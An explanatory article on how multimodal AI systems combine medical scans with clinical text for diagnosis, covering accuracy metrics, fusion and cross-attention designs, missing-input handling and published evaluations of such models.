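# AI diagnosis from scans and clinical text: how it works and what clinicians need to know about its reliability

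## What is diagnosis support from images and text, and what does reliability mean?

Diagnosis support from images and text uses software to analyze a medical image together with written information about the patient. The software returns a possible diagnosis, a score or a draft report for a clinician to check. The image may be an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, an ultrasound recording or a photograph of the skin or eye. The written information, called the clinical context, includes symptoms, medical history, test results, the reason for the scan and earlier reports. A model that accepts more than one kind of input is called multimodal.

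Radiologists already read a scan together with the request from the doctor who ordered it, because many images can be interpreted in more than one way on their own.

### Why a scan needs a history

On a chest X-ray, healthy lung looks dark because air lets the beam through. A white patch means something has replaced the air in the lung's small air sacs, but the X-ray often gives little indication of what. *Nosocomial Pneumonia in the Era of Multidrug-Resistance* lists watery fluid, inflammatory fluid, blood and cells among the possibilities. Signs that look more specific can also have several causes. In an "air bronchogram", airways that still hold air appear as dark branches against white lung. This is a classic sign of pneumonia, but *Chest imaging using signs, symbols, and naturalistic images* also lists fluid from a failing heart, bleeding and dead lung tissue as causes.

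In an invented case, a 79-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with fever and a cough. She is too weak to stand, so a radiographer takes a portable chest X-ray at the bedside, with the beam passing from front to back. The film shows a hazy white area at the base of the right lung and a heart that looks large. Her record includes a report from the previous year that mentions heart failure.

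The fever and cough suggest pneumonia, which calls for antibiotics. The old report and the large heart suggest fluid from heart failure, which calls for drugs that clear the fluid. She may well have both. The large heart is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heart sits near the front of the chest and a front-to-back beam from a nearby tube magnifies it, as *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* explains. Her symptoms don't settle the diagnosis either, since symptoms are neither sensitive nor specific for pneumonia in older people, according to *Rational Use of CT-Scan for the Diagnosis of Pneumonia*, which also reports that chest X-rays perform poorly against CT and that readers of the same film often disagree. Heart failure is also hard to diagnose on a film when the patient has pneumonia or chronic lung disease, according to *Pulmonary Congestion Assessment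 in Heart Failure*. *AI-Based Algorithm to Detect Heart and Lung Disease* reports that 20% of acute heart failure patients first receive a wrong diagnosis.

In *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) concluded that clinical information makes radiologists more accurate, though the size of the gain varies a good deal. They reviewed 20 studies, most of which had the same radiologists read the same images twice with different amounts of information. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists read CT scans of 84 people, and their accuracy in finding primary tumours rose from 77% to 87% once they had the clinical details. The reader with one year's experience gained most. The gain is smaller for plain X-rays. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment in which the accuracy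 of five experienced radiologists rose from 77% to 80%. The study in Castillo's review most similar to the invented patient's case used five readers and 247 chest X-rays, and it found no significant difference.

A history can also mislead. In an experiment described by Castillo and colleagues, four readers looked at ambiguous chest X-rays of children, some of them normal. They reported significantly more signs of disease on the normal films when these came with a history suggesting a lung infection. In a study of CT reports, five requests contained wrong information, and three of those reports became less accurate after the radiologist read the request. Wrong or missing information is common, and it also reaches any software that reads the request. When researchers compared 315 scan requests with the doctors' own notes, they judged that gaps or errors in the request could have affected the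 reading in 43% of cases.

### Three kinds of system

An image-only detector takes a scan and marks or scores findings that its developer chose in advance. For example, DeepHealth's chest X-ray software detects and outlines suspected abnormalities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). For the 79-year-old, such a detector could mark the hazy area. Its input would not include her fever or the old report, so the clinician would have to consider both alongside its output.

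Purpose-built multimodal models are trained to do a particular clinical task using an image and selected patient data. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of models that read images with patient information. One model combined ultrasound video of nodules at the edge of the lung with the patient's age, sex, smoking history and respiratory diseases to separate benign nodules from malignant ones. Another combined retinal scans with 45 clinical measurements to detect coronary artery disease. Designs differ in the stage at which the model combines the two sources, a process called fusion.

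A general vision-language model (VLM) joins a language model to an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. The user supplies an image and a written prompt and gets an answer in text. Nobody has to specify the possible findings or the format of the patient's history beforehand. The review includes tests of GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often on a few dozen patients, and newer models have since replaced all three.

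The last two kinds overlap, because some companies now build VLMs for radiology alone. For instance, Harrison.ai's report-drafting software analyses the current image, earlier images, the clinical history and previous reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The 79-year-old's case requires these same inputs.

Image-only detectors are the kind in ordinary clinical use. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026, 76% of them in radiology. Not all of these are detectors, because the list also includes scanners with built-in AI and treatment-planning software. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classed 57.5% of the American entries it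 examined, and 38.4% of the Australian ones, as interpreting images or signals. As Lee and Youn (2026) note in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, an authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the product. Figures on actual use come mostly from vendors. Aidoc (2026), whose products include a cleared tool for sorting abdominal CT scans by urgency, reports that its platform supports decisions at nearly 2,000 hospitals.

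As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which includes VLMs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA was taking comments until 19 October 2026 on how it should regulate them. Harrison.ai's drafting software was still investigational in late November, although the FDA had given it a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

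"Research" can still involve very large numbers of patients. Mosaic Clinical Technologies states in *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* that its investigational VLMs had drafted findings for nearly 8 million exams by 22 October 2026, under a research protocol and with a radiologist reviewing each draft. Purpose-built, non-generative models have mostly stayed in smaller studies. *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology* lists several such models for cancer care as research-stage, some with little testing beyond the data used to build them. Eauchai and colleagues judged most of the 18 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias and made no firm recommendation for using VLMs on their own.

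### Counting right and wrong answers

A hypothetical model labels each chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and a later CT scan shows whether the patient has pneumonia. Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model labels "pneumonia". Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it labels "no pneumonia". The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and it labels 1,000 X-rays in each of two settings. The share of patients who have pneumonia, called the base rate or prevalence, is 30% in the first setting and 5% in the second.

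| Patients per 1,000 | Flagged, has pneumonia | Flagged, no pneumonia | Not flagged, has pneumonia | Not flagged, no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% prevalence | 270 | 140 | 30 | 560 |
| 5% prevalence | 45 | 190 | 5 | 760 |

A clinician with a flagged film in hand needs a different number, the positive predictive value: of the patients the model flags, how many have the disease? At 30% prevalence it is 270 out of 410, or 66%. At 5% it is 45 out of 235, or 19%. The model is the same in both settings, and so are its sensitivity and specificity, yet in the second setting four flags in five are false alarms, simply because there are so many more healthy patients to flag by mistake. In general:

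positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease, rises from 95% at 30% prevalence to 99% at 5%.

The 79-year-old's fever and cough put her in a group where pneumonia is common, so a flag on her film is more likely to be correct than the same flag on the film of someone having a routine check before surgery. But if a multimodal model has already raised its score because of the fever, a doctor who raises it again for the same reason counts the fever twice.

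The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they shift with the mix of patients. Among older people with heart failure, more films without pneumonia contain white areas, and a model may well flag more of them. If specificity in that group were 60%, the positive predictive value at 30% prevalence would drop from 66% to 49%, so only about half of the flagged patients would have pneumonia.

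Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can be misleadingly high when a disease is rare. At 5% prevalence, a program that answered "no pneumonia" for every film would be 95% accurate and miss every case. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. That program scores 50%, and the invented model scores 85% in both settings.

Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the model flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6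 and 0.1, the patient with pneumonia has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Researchers also calculate AUROC for human readers, by asking them how sure they are that disease is present. In one of the studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, eight readers of 109 X-rays had an average AUROC of 0.75 without the clinical history and 0.84 with it.

Halving all four scores in that example would leave the AUROC at 0.75, because only their order counts. AUROC therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of disease. It also doesn't show how many patients with the disease a hospital would miss at the threshold it uses. For that reason, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, want developers to report the consequences of missed cases and false alarms at thresholds that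 clinicians have chosen. Some false alarms are acceptable in a screening tool for the sake of sensitivity, whereas a tool that confirms a diagnosis before treatment needs high specificity.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

A clinician who asks whether a model is reliable may mean any of four properties, and evidence that a model has one is weak evidence that it has the others.

The simplest meaning of reliability is that the model is usually right. Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values measure this for a stated group of patients and a stated threshold. Most published studies address reliability in this sense.

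A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a VLM answers "heart failure" for the 79-year-old and a CT scan confirms it. The answer may have depended on the pattern of fluid in her lungs, or on the words "heart failure" in last year's report. Her doctor cannot tell which from the answer alone, and it counts as correct in an accuracy table either way. But if the model relied on the report, it could give the same answer for the next patient who has that phrase in the record and an ordinary pneumonia on the film. Researchers use "grounding" to mean how much an answer depends on the relevant evidence in the patient's image. False text can steer a language model. Baydili and colleagues describe simulated cases containing invented clinical details, which the models often elaborated on. A cautionary prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

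Reliability also includes warning clinicians when an answer may be wrong. A model that errs on one film in ten is far more useful if it reports low confidence on that film, or gives no diagnosis and requests a better image. For a hazy portable film in a feverish patient with a weak heart, the best available answer may be that the film cannot distinguish pneumonia from heart failure. Errors are harder to recognize with generative models because their prose is equally fluent when the content is wrong.

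Finally, clinicians may mean that performance holds steady when circumstances change. Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and referral habits, and Baydili and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy in a new setting. A model tested on standing patients may do worse on bedside films like this one. The results of models that read text can also vary with wording. The same review cites an evaluation of earlier language models on 2,400 real patient cases, in which the results changed with the amount and order of the clinical information. One doctor might write "fever and cough, known heart failure" on the 79-year-old's request, and another "known heart failure, now fever and cough". If the model diagnoses only pneumonia from the first and only heart failure from the second, at least one answer is wrong, because the patient and her film are the same.

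## How does a model combine a scan with a clinical description?

A neural network can combine the 79-year-old's film with her doctor's request only after turning both into numbers. An image encoder converts the film into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for the words. A fusion step combines the vectors, or scores computed from them, and a final layer turns the result into an output such as "pneumonia, 0.67". The stage at which fusion happens affects the mistakes a system can make.

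### From pixels and words to vectors

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A single pixel has almost no medical meaning, so the image encoder summarises patterns across many pixels. Convolutional networks, such as the widely used ResNet, slide small filters across the picture. Their early layers respond to edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes, such as the border of the heart. Vision transformers cut the picture into squares and turn each square into a vector, called a token. They also add numbers to each token to record the square's position. *Medical transformer for multimodal survival prediction in intensive care* describes a model for chest X-rays that uses squares 16 pixels wide. At that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 tokens.

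*A Transformer-based representation-learning model with unified processing of multimodal input* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes IRENE, an early attempt to process images, free text and laboratory results in a single network. The researchers shrank chest X-rays to 256 by 256 pixels and tested the model on the central 224 by 224. Hospital X-rays are usually more than 2,000 pixels wide, so shrinking them this far loses fine detail.

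A text encoder splits the request into words or parts of words, called tokens, and assigns a vector to each. It then adjusts each vector according to the surrounding words, so "failure" gets a different vector after "heart" than after "treatment". IRENE used BERT, a general text encoder, and kept only the first 40 words of the patient's complaint and history, so it would not receive "known heart failure" if the phrase came later. IRENE also turned each of 92 laboratory results into a token, and added one token each for age and sex.

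Developers set the values in these vectors by training the model. They run it on past cases with known diagnoses, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. IRENE's training cases came from 44,628 patients at West China Hospital, and the right answers were the diagnoses at discharge. Its final layer gives a separate score for each of eight lung diseases. Heart failure is not among them, so IRENE could not output that diagnosis for the 79-year-old, whatever the film and record showed.

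### Combining scores or combining features

In late fusion, one model scores the image, another scores the clinical information, and a simple rule combines the two scores. Zhou and colleagues built a late-fusion system that averaged the two probabilities, to compare with IRENE. Staff can inspect each score separately, and one model still works if the other's input is missing. But the image model receives only the 79-year-old's film and the text model only her clinical information, so neither can learn that the hazy area and her fever mean more together than separately.

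A language model can also combine image results with a clinical description. In IOMIDS, an eye-disease system that Eauchai and colleagues reviewed, image classifiers score photographs of the eye. The system drops diagnoses with low scores and passes the rest to ChatGPT in a prompt, along with a prediction based on the patient's own description. Its best accuracy in external testing was 81.1%, compared with 72.5% from text alone. ChatGPT receives only the classifiers' conclusions, so it cannot detect anything in the photograph that they missed.

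Joint fusion combines the vectors before the system computes any diagnosis. *MI-DenseCFNet* describes a model that distinguishes pneumonia caused by *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria from that caused by *Aspergillus* fungus. A convolutional network turns the patient's CT images into one vector, and a second network turns symptoms, laboratory results and imaging features into another. The model joins the two vectors end to end, and a final network computes a score for each diagnosis. Because the final network receives both sets of features, it can learn that a white patch is stronger evidence of infection in a patient with fever. Zhou and colleagues call this design "early fusion", a name that other researchers often use only for combining the raw inputs.

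IRENE's developers set aside 3,558 patients for testing. On these patients, the average AUROC over the eight diseases was 0.805 for a model that used only the X-ray, 0.826 for late fusion and 0.835 for joint fusion. Adding the clinical information raised the average by only about 0.02 with late fusion and 0.03 with joint fusion.

### Cross-attention

Joint fusion of this kind squeezes the whole film into one vector before the text has any influence. A faint mark in one corner may disappear from the summary before the model processes the word that makes it important. Cross-attention keeps the tokens separate and calculates how much each word should affect each square of the image, or the reverse:

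Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of vectors called queries, keys and values. When the model uses words to update the image tokens, it computes one query from each image token, and one key and one value from each word. The query represents what would be relevant to that image token, the key represents what the word is relevant to, and the value holds the content that the word will add.

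The calculation has three steps:

1. QKᵀ compares every query with every key. The model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so a good match gives a high score. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors (64 in IRENE), stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long.
2. The softmax function turns the scores for each square into positive weights that add up to 1.
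3. The model uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, and adds it to the square's own vector.

Suppose the square covers the hazy base of the right lung, and the words "fever", "cough" and "known" have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The square's new vector therefore takes most of its added content from "fever", and now represents something closer to "white patch in a feverish patient" than to "white patch".

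IRENE applies cross-attention in both directions, so words update image squares and image squares update words. Ten further layers then process all the tokens together. IRENE's average AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.835 for joint fusion, but cross-attention does not explain the whole gap. IRENE received the patient's complaint word by word, whereas the joint and late fusion systems received it as a single averaged vector of extracted symptoms. The developers tested cross-attention more directly by replacing those layers with ordinary ones, which lowered AUROC to 0.858. With cross-attention in only one direction, it was 0.884. All the patients came from one hospital, and the same team built or adapted every competing system.

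*Prediction of tumor origin in cancers of unknown primary origin* later adapted IRENE's attention layers for a model that uses images of cancer cells to estimate where in the body the cancer began.

The model mentioned earlier that detects coronary artery disease from retinal scans is more recent and much smaller. It is based on the theory that the disease also affects small vessels in the eye. Li, Dong and colleagues developed it with 383 patients from four hospitals (*Noninvasive Coronary Artery Disease Detection Using Retinal Images*, 2025). Three ResNet encoders process three types of retinal image. Another network encodes the 45 clinical measurements as numbers, and BiomedBERT, a text encoder trained on medical writing, encodes the same measurements written out as text. Cross-attention then links the images and the clinical data.

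The researchers added the clinical information in stages, roughly as a hospital would collect it, and measured AUROC with and without the images.

| Clinical information available | Without retinal images | With retinal images |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Plus chest pain symptoms | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Plus medical history | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Plus medications | 0.86 | 0.88 |
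| Plus laboratory tests | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Plus heart tracing (ECG) | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The images made a statistically significant difference in the first three rows, but not once the model had the list of medications. The images alone scored 0.80, so they contain information, but the full clinical record made most of it redundant. Baydili and colleagues argue that a multimodal system should have to beat the best single source of information, and this system did not clearly do so with the full record.

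The patients' medications are doubtful evidence here. Nearly 99% of the patients with narrowed arteries were taking statins, compared with 73% of the others. Li and colleagues enrolled patients who had already had angiography, the test that settles the diagnosis, and recorded their medications afterward. Doctors may therefore have prescribed some of these drugs because of the result the model was supposed to predict. Even a prescription written before the test may show that a doctor already suspected the disease.

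### How a vision-language model does it

Unlike IRENE and the retinal model, a VLM has no fixed list of diagnoses. In one common design, LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an image encoder turns the film into tokens, and a small connecting network converts these into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image tokens, the doctor's question and any clinical text the user has supplied as one long sequence.

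The language model applies the attention formula above, but takes the queries, keys and values all from that sequence. Words can therefore draw on parts of the image and on other words in every layer. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Some VLMs keep the image tokens outside the sequence and connect them to the language model through cross-attention layers.

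Developers usually train such a model in stages. Training for EyeFM, an eye-disease model with the LLaVA design, started with the image component, then used pairs of images and reports, and finally examples of instructions and answers.

Because of this design, the model doesn't give the 79-year-old's film a separate score that a doctor could compare with one for her history. Last year's report and today's film are parts of the same sequence, and the model has to work out from wording and position which evidence is current. The model's own words also become input, so if its answer begins "The findings suggest heart failure", those words influence every sentence that follows, including the description of the film.

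The image-text pairs used in training also matter. A caption or report mostly describes what is visible in the image, whereas a patient's history is useful because it adds facts the image does not show. Zhou and colleagues gave this difference as a reason why GIT, a small VLM pretrained on tens of millions of image-text pairs, reached only 0.848 on their lung diseases after further training on their data. GIT is far smaller than current VLMs, so its score is weak evidence of how well they would perform, but captions and reports still differ from patient histories in this way.

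Outsiders often cannot check how a commercial model is designed. Eauchai and colleagues found that none of the studies that tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet described how the developers had built the model.

### Using the record as a filter

Some systems never mix image and text vectors. They use the record to decide which image results to keep, or which patients to test.

*EXACT-Net* (Hooshangnejad, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to outline lung tumours on CT scans before radiotherapy. Its detector marked too many harmless spots, so the researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract from each patient's reports which of the five lung lobes contained the tumour. The system then discarded every detection outside that lobe. In one patient, the detector marked seven spots and the filter removed five, leaving the two real tumours.

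With the filter, the result matched the known tumours in 7 of 10 patients, compared with 2 of 10 without it. Because there were only ten patients, the 95% confidence interval around that 70% is wide, from about 35% to 93%. The reports already gave the site of a confirmed cancer, so the experiment shows that a record can help locate a known tumour but gives little evidence about finding an unknown one. The filter can only remove detections, so it could not help in two of the three failures, where the detector had missed the tumour. In the third, false detections remained inside the correct lobe. If a report named the wrong lobe, the filter would discard the real tumour and keep any false detections in that lobe.

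TARGET-AI uses the patient's record earlier, to choose whom to test. Evangelos Oikonomou and collaborators at Yale developed it to help health systems decide "when and how to deploy AI", he said in an announcement reported in *Balancing AI usage in healthcare* (Brady, 2026). Its first model uses coded diagnoses, treatments and test results to identify people at high risk of structural heart disease, such as a weak heart muscle or a narrowed valve. A second model then analyses images of those people's ECGs.

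*TARGET-AI* reports that selecting patients first reduced false positives by a median of 87.8% across the heart conditions in a group of 5,198 people, compared with running the ECG model on everyone. Among 33,518 volunteers in the UK Biobank research project, the reduction was 61.7%, with no loss of sensitivity. Selecting patients first also worked better than giving the model the record and the ECG together without selection. Eauchai and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.54 to 0.89 with selection and 0.12 to 0.57 without. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number from 0 to 1.

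Part of the gain comes from the condition being more common in a group chosen for high risk. But people the first model doesn't select get no ECG reading, and someone who rarely sees a doctor may have too little in their record to be selected.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Once the record has raised the chance of disease, whether through a filter, a fused score or a doctor's judgement, the next piece of evidence should update that higher chance. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

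A likelihood ratio is the number of times more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. If 60% of patients with pneumonia have a certain history and 20% of patients without pneumonia have it, the ratio is 3. To update the odds, multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With a base rate of 10%, the history changes the odds from 1/9 to 1/3, a 25% chance. Suppose the film then shows a finding with a likelihood ratio of 6, which 60% of patients with pneumonia have and 10% of the others. The odds become 1/3 × 6 = 2, or two to one, a 67% chance. The same calculation works with 1,000 patients:

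| Group | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Patients with the history | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Patients with the history and the image finding | 36 | 18 | 67% |

Now suppose that a multimodal model has used both the history and the film, and correctly reports 67%. The doctor assumes that the score comes from the film alone and multiplies the odds by 3 again to account for the history. The odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. The doctor now expects about one in seven such patients not to have pneumonia, but the true figure is still one in three (18 of the 54 in the last row). Clinicians therefore need to know which information a score already includes before they adjust it.

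A late fusion system would make the same mistake if its "image" model had also received the request form. A subtler problem arises when two findings overlap. The 79-year-old's old report of heart failure and her large heart on today's film may reflect the same fact. If a finding has a ratio of 6 in patients generally but only 2 among those who already have the history, it raises the chance from 25% to 40%, not to 67%. Joint fusion and cross-attention can learn this kind of overlap from cases that include both inputs, unlike a fixed rule for multiplying two scores.

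Averaging the scores makes the opposite error in the example, giving too low a probability. The history alone gives 25% and the film alone gives 40%, so the average is 32.5%, but the two findings together make pneumonia more likely than not. AUROC may not reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### When an input is missing

Hospitals often have a scan without a useful request, or a long patient record but no usable scan. Late fusion scores the scan and the text separately, so it can use whichever score is available. Joint fusion and cross-attention models are usually built to take every input, so developers have to supply a substitute for whatever is missing.

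The crudest way to handle a missing image is to replace its vector with zeros, which, as *GLR-MM* (2026) points out, gives the model no estimate of what is missing. Developers can instead train a special token that means "no image", or train a model with incomplete inputs to imitate one that has them all. They can also estimate the missing vector, as the system in *GLR-MM* does from the patient's remaining data and from other patients. The estimate may help the model to function, but it contains no new observation. A reconstructed X-ray of the 79-year-old could show only what is typical of patients with similar records, not the state of her lungs that day. *Context-driven Missing-Modality Learning for Robust Medical Diagnosis with Image-Tabular Data* (2026) also warns that artificial features without fine detail can interfere with the real ones.

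*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes a model with a separate route for each input and for each combination of inputs. When an input is missing, the model switches off every route that needs it and gives more weight to the remaining routes, without retraining or inventing data to replace the missing input.

When an input is missing, a model's performance can drop by more than the lost information explains. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models trained on text and images but tested without the images. Both had the same text, so any shortfall in the second group came from how those models had learned to use it. In a test on everyday pictures and sentences, the gap was among the largest for cross-attention. The study links the gap to dependencies between text and image that form during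 training.

Without the X-ray, IRENE's AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.543, close to chance, even though it still had the patient's complaint and 92 laboratory results. Those should allow better predictions than that, so the fall may reflect how IRENE handles a missing input. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it was not designed to cope with the loss of a whole input. A hospital that often lacks one input may do better with a separate model trained without it.

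Published accuracy figures may not show how well a model handles missing inputs, because researchers often leave incomplete cases out. Li and colleagues excluded 75 of their 458 eligible patients because the retinal images of both eyes were unusable. *GLR-MM* did test missing inputs, but it deleted them at random, which makes the test easier than clinical practice, where inputs are missing for a reason. A very ill patient may be too weak for a good X-ray, and a doctor who isn't worried may not order blood tests. A missing input then carries information about the patient, and a model can come to depend on it.

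### Why a model may lean on the easier input

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, using whichever input helps. Suppose most training patients with heart failure have the words "heart failure" in their records and few other patients do. The model soon learns to identify most heart failure cases from the words alone. Little error is left, so training makes only small changes to the image encoder, which may never learn to recognise fluid in the lungs well. This weakness stays hidden until the model is given a patient whose record omits the diagnosis or states it incorrectly. If the model then follows the text even though the scan shows the correct diagnosis, researchers call the failure text dominance.

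The imbalance is greatest when the text already contains a reading of the image. The model in *CheXFuse* (2026) classifies chest X-rays using both the image and the finished radiology report, and the report was far more informative than the image. The study therefore presents its results as a test of combining unequal inputs, not as a simulation of screening before a radiologist has read the X-ray. The text in *Cross-Center Vision–Language Transformer for Robust Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Diagnosis* can also include the radiologist's impression and BI-RADS category, a standard grade of suspicion for breast cancer. When a model is given such text, its high accuracy is partly due to the radiologist's own accuracy.

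The image can dominate too. Zhou and colleagues compared IRENE with Perceiver, a DeepMind model that takes all its inputs as one long row of numbers. They argue that whichever input fills most of the row has the most influence, and an image usually fills more of it than a short note. Perceiver did better than joint fusion on chest X-rays, but it lost that advantage when predicting which COVID-19 patients would need intensive care or die, a task for which the scans were less informative. By the same argument, text could dominate the image in a VLM whose prompt includes years of records.

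One remedy is modality dropout, in which developers randomly withhold the text or the image during training. The model must then sometimes diagnose from the image alone, which forces the image encoder to improve and also prepares the model for missing inputs. Zhou and colleagues suggested it for future versions of IRENE, and *CheXFuse* lists it as future work, along with adjustable weights for each input and penalties for relying too heavily on one. However, dropout trains a model to work with one input at a time, so it does not train it to choose which input to follow when the image and the text disagree.

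## How accurate are these systems, alone and in clinicians' hands?

In a systematic review, Eauchai and colleagues searched eight research databases in December 2025 for studies in which a model diagnosed real adult patients from both an image and written information. They screened 11,026 records, and 18 studies qualified. Six of these compared a multimodal model with one that had only the image or only the text, and the multimodal model was more accurate in all six. Four studies compared models with physicians, or compared physicians with and without a model's help. The studies differed too much in their patients, diseases and measures for the reviewers to combine the results into one figure.

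The multimodal models did better in all six comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Relevant facts about a patient usually help, and a team that builds a multimodal model has little reason to publish it if it performs worse than their own image-only version. Some of the comparisons also set a low bar. The model compared with EXACT-Net lacked the reports that gave each tumour's location, and the retinal model had a clear advantage over the images alone but not over the full clinical record.

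The reviewers rated 13 of the 18 evaluations as having a high risk of bias, three a low risk and two an unclear risk. Their main reasons were small samples, poor reporting of other factors that could explain the results, and a lack of testing on patients from elsewhere.

### Why small, selected samples flatter a model

Nine of the 18 studies tested existing commercial models, and seven of those nine used 60 patients or fewer, a size at which chance has a large effect on the results. For example, a model that is right for 60% of patients in the long run will usually score between 45% and 75% when tested on 40 patients. If ten teams each test it on a different group of 40 patients, the best result will typically be about 72%, and researchers are more likely to write up a good result than a poor one.

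Measured accuracy also depends on which patients a study includes. Doctors picked the cases for both GPT-4V studies in the review, one on eye disease and one on brain MRI. Doctors choosing cases for a study tend to prefer those with a confirmed diagnosis and a clear image. If a model is right on 90% of textbook cases and 60% of ambiguous ones, its accuracy would be 75% in a clinic where half the cases are ambiguous, but 87% in a study where only one in ten is. Such a study would probably leave out a patient like the 79-year-old, who had a hazy portable film and two plausible diagnoses.

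Researchers often select the text too. Only three of the 18 studies took it directly from electronic health records. Others used short summaries, which may leave out irrelevant and misleading parts of the record when the writer already knows the diagnosis. Eauchai and colleagues expect some of these models to do worse on real records for this reason. Most of the studies also omitted basic facts about their patients, such as age, sex and other illnesses, so clinicians can't check whether those patients resembled their own.

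### What the second input adds

The eye study gave GPT-4V photographs from 40 patients, with and without a description of the clinical context. The model was right for 27 patients (67.5%) with the context and 19 (47.5%) without it. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.033), but the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 52% to 80%. The review gives no result for the text alone, so it is unclear how much the photographs added.

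Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, made the opposite comparison on a larger scale. Their benchmark, RadM-Bench, has 720 radiology cases. Half are English-language teaching cases from Eurorad, a public online collection, and half are routine cases from a Chinese hospital. They gave ten models the clinical history alone, and then the history with images. Each model had to list five diagnoses in order of likelihood.

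Two radiologists graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. A diagnosis earned 1 point for the right class of disease, 2 if it also gave either the site or the cause, and 3 if it gave both. The researchers multiplied the points by 1 for the first diagnosis on the list, 0.8 for the second, and so on down to 0.2 for the fifth. The highest result became the answer's score. If the 79-year-old had bacterial pneumonia in the lower right lung, "pneumonia" in first place would earn 1, and the full diagnosis in second place would earn 2.4.

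No model averaged as much as 1.5 out of 3 on either half of the benchmark. The four commercial models had these average scores on the routine cases:

| Model | History alone | History and selected images | History and full scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning version) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

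Adding selected images raised the average score for all ten models. For the six larger models that Wu and colleagues examined case by case, the images improved the score in 20% to 28% of routine cases but lowered it in 4% to 12%.

A radiologist had selected those images because they were informative, and selecting them is a good part of the diagnostic work. When given the full CT or MRI scan as a video instead, all eight models that could process every frame scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better with the full scan than with no scan at all. The radiologist had also given the models some help with the videos by setting the brightness and contrast of each one to suit the disease in question. A hospital that sent unprepared scans to one of these models should therefore not expect the scores in the middle column.

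The source of the cases changed the ranking of the models. With selected images, OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones, whereas InternVL3-78B, an open model from Shanghai AI Lab, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. One possible reason is that o3's training data included some of the Eurorad cases, or discussions of them. The teaching cases also involved more rare diseases (46%, against 9% of the routine ones). To test whether the Chinese text had lowered scores on the routine cases, Wu and colleagues translated those histories into English. Scores on the history alone fell for all ten models, o3's from 0.59 to 0.40, so the Chinese text was probably not the cause, although the translation may have lost information. Developers have since released newer models, and these scores are a poor guide to how those would perform.

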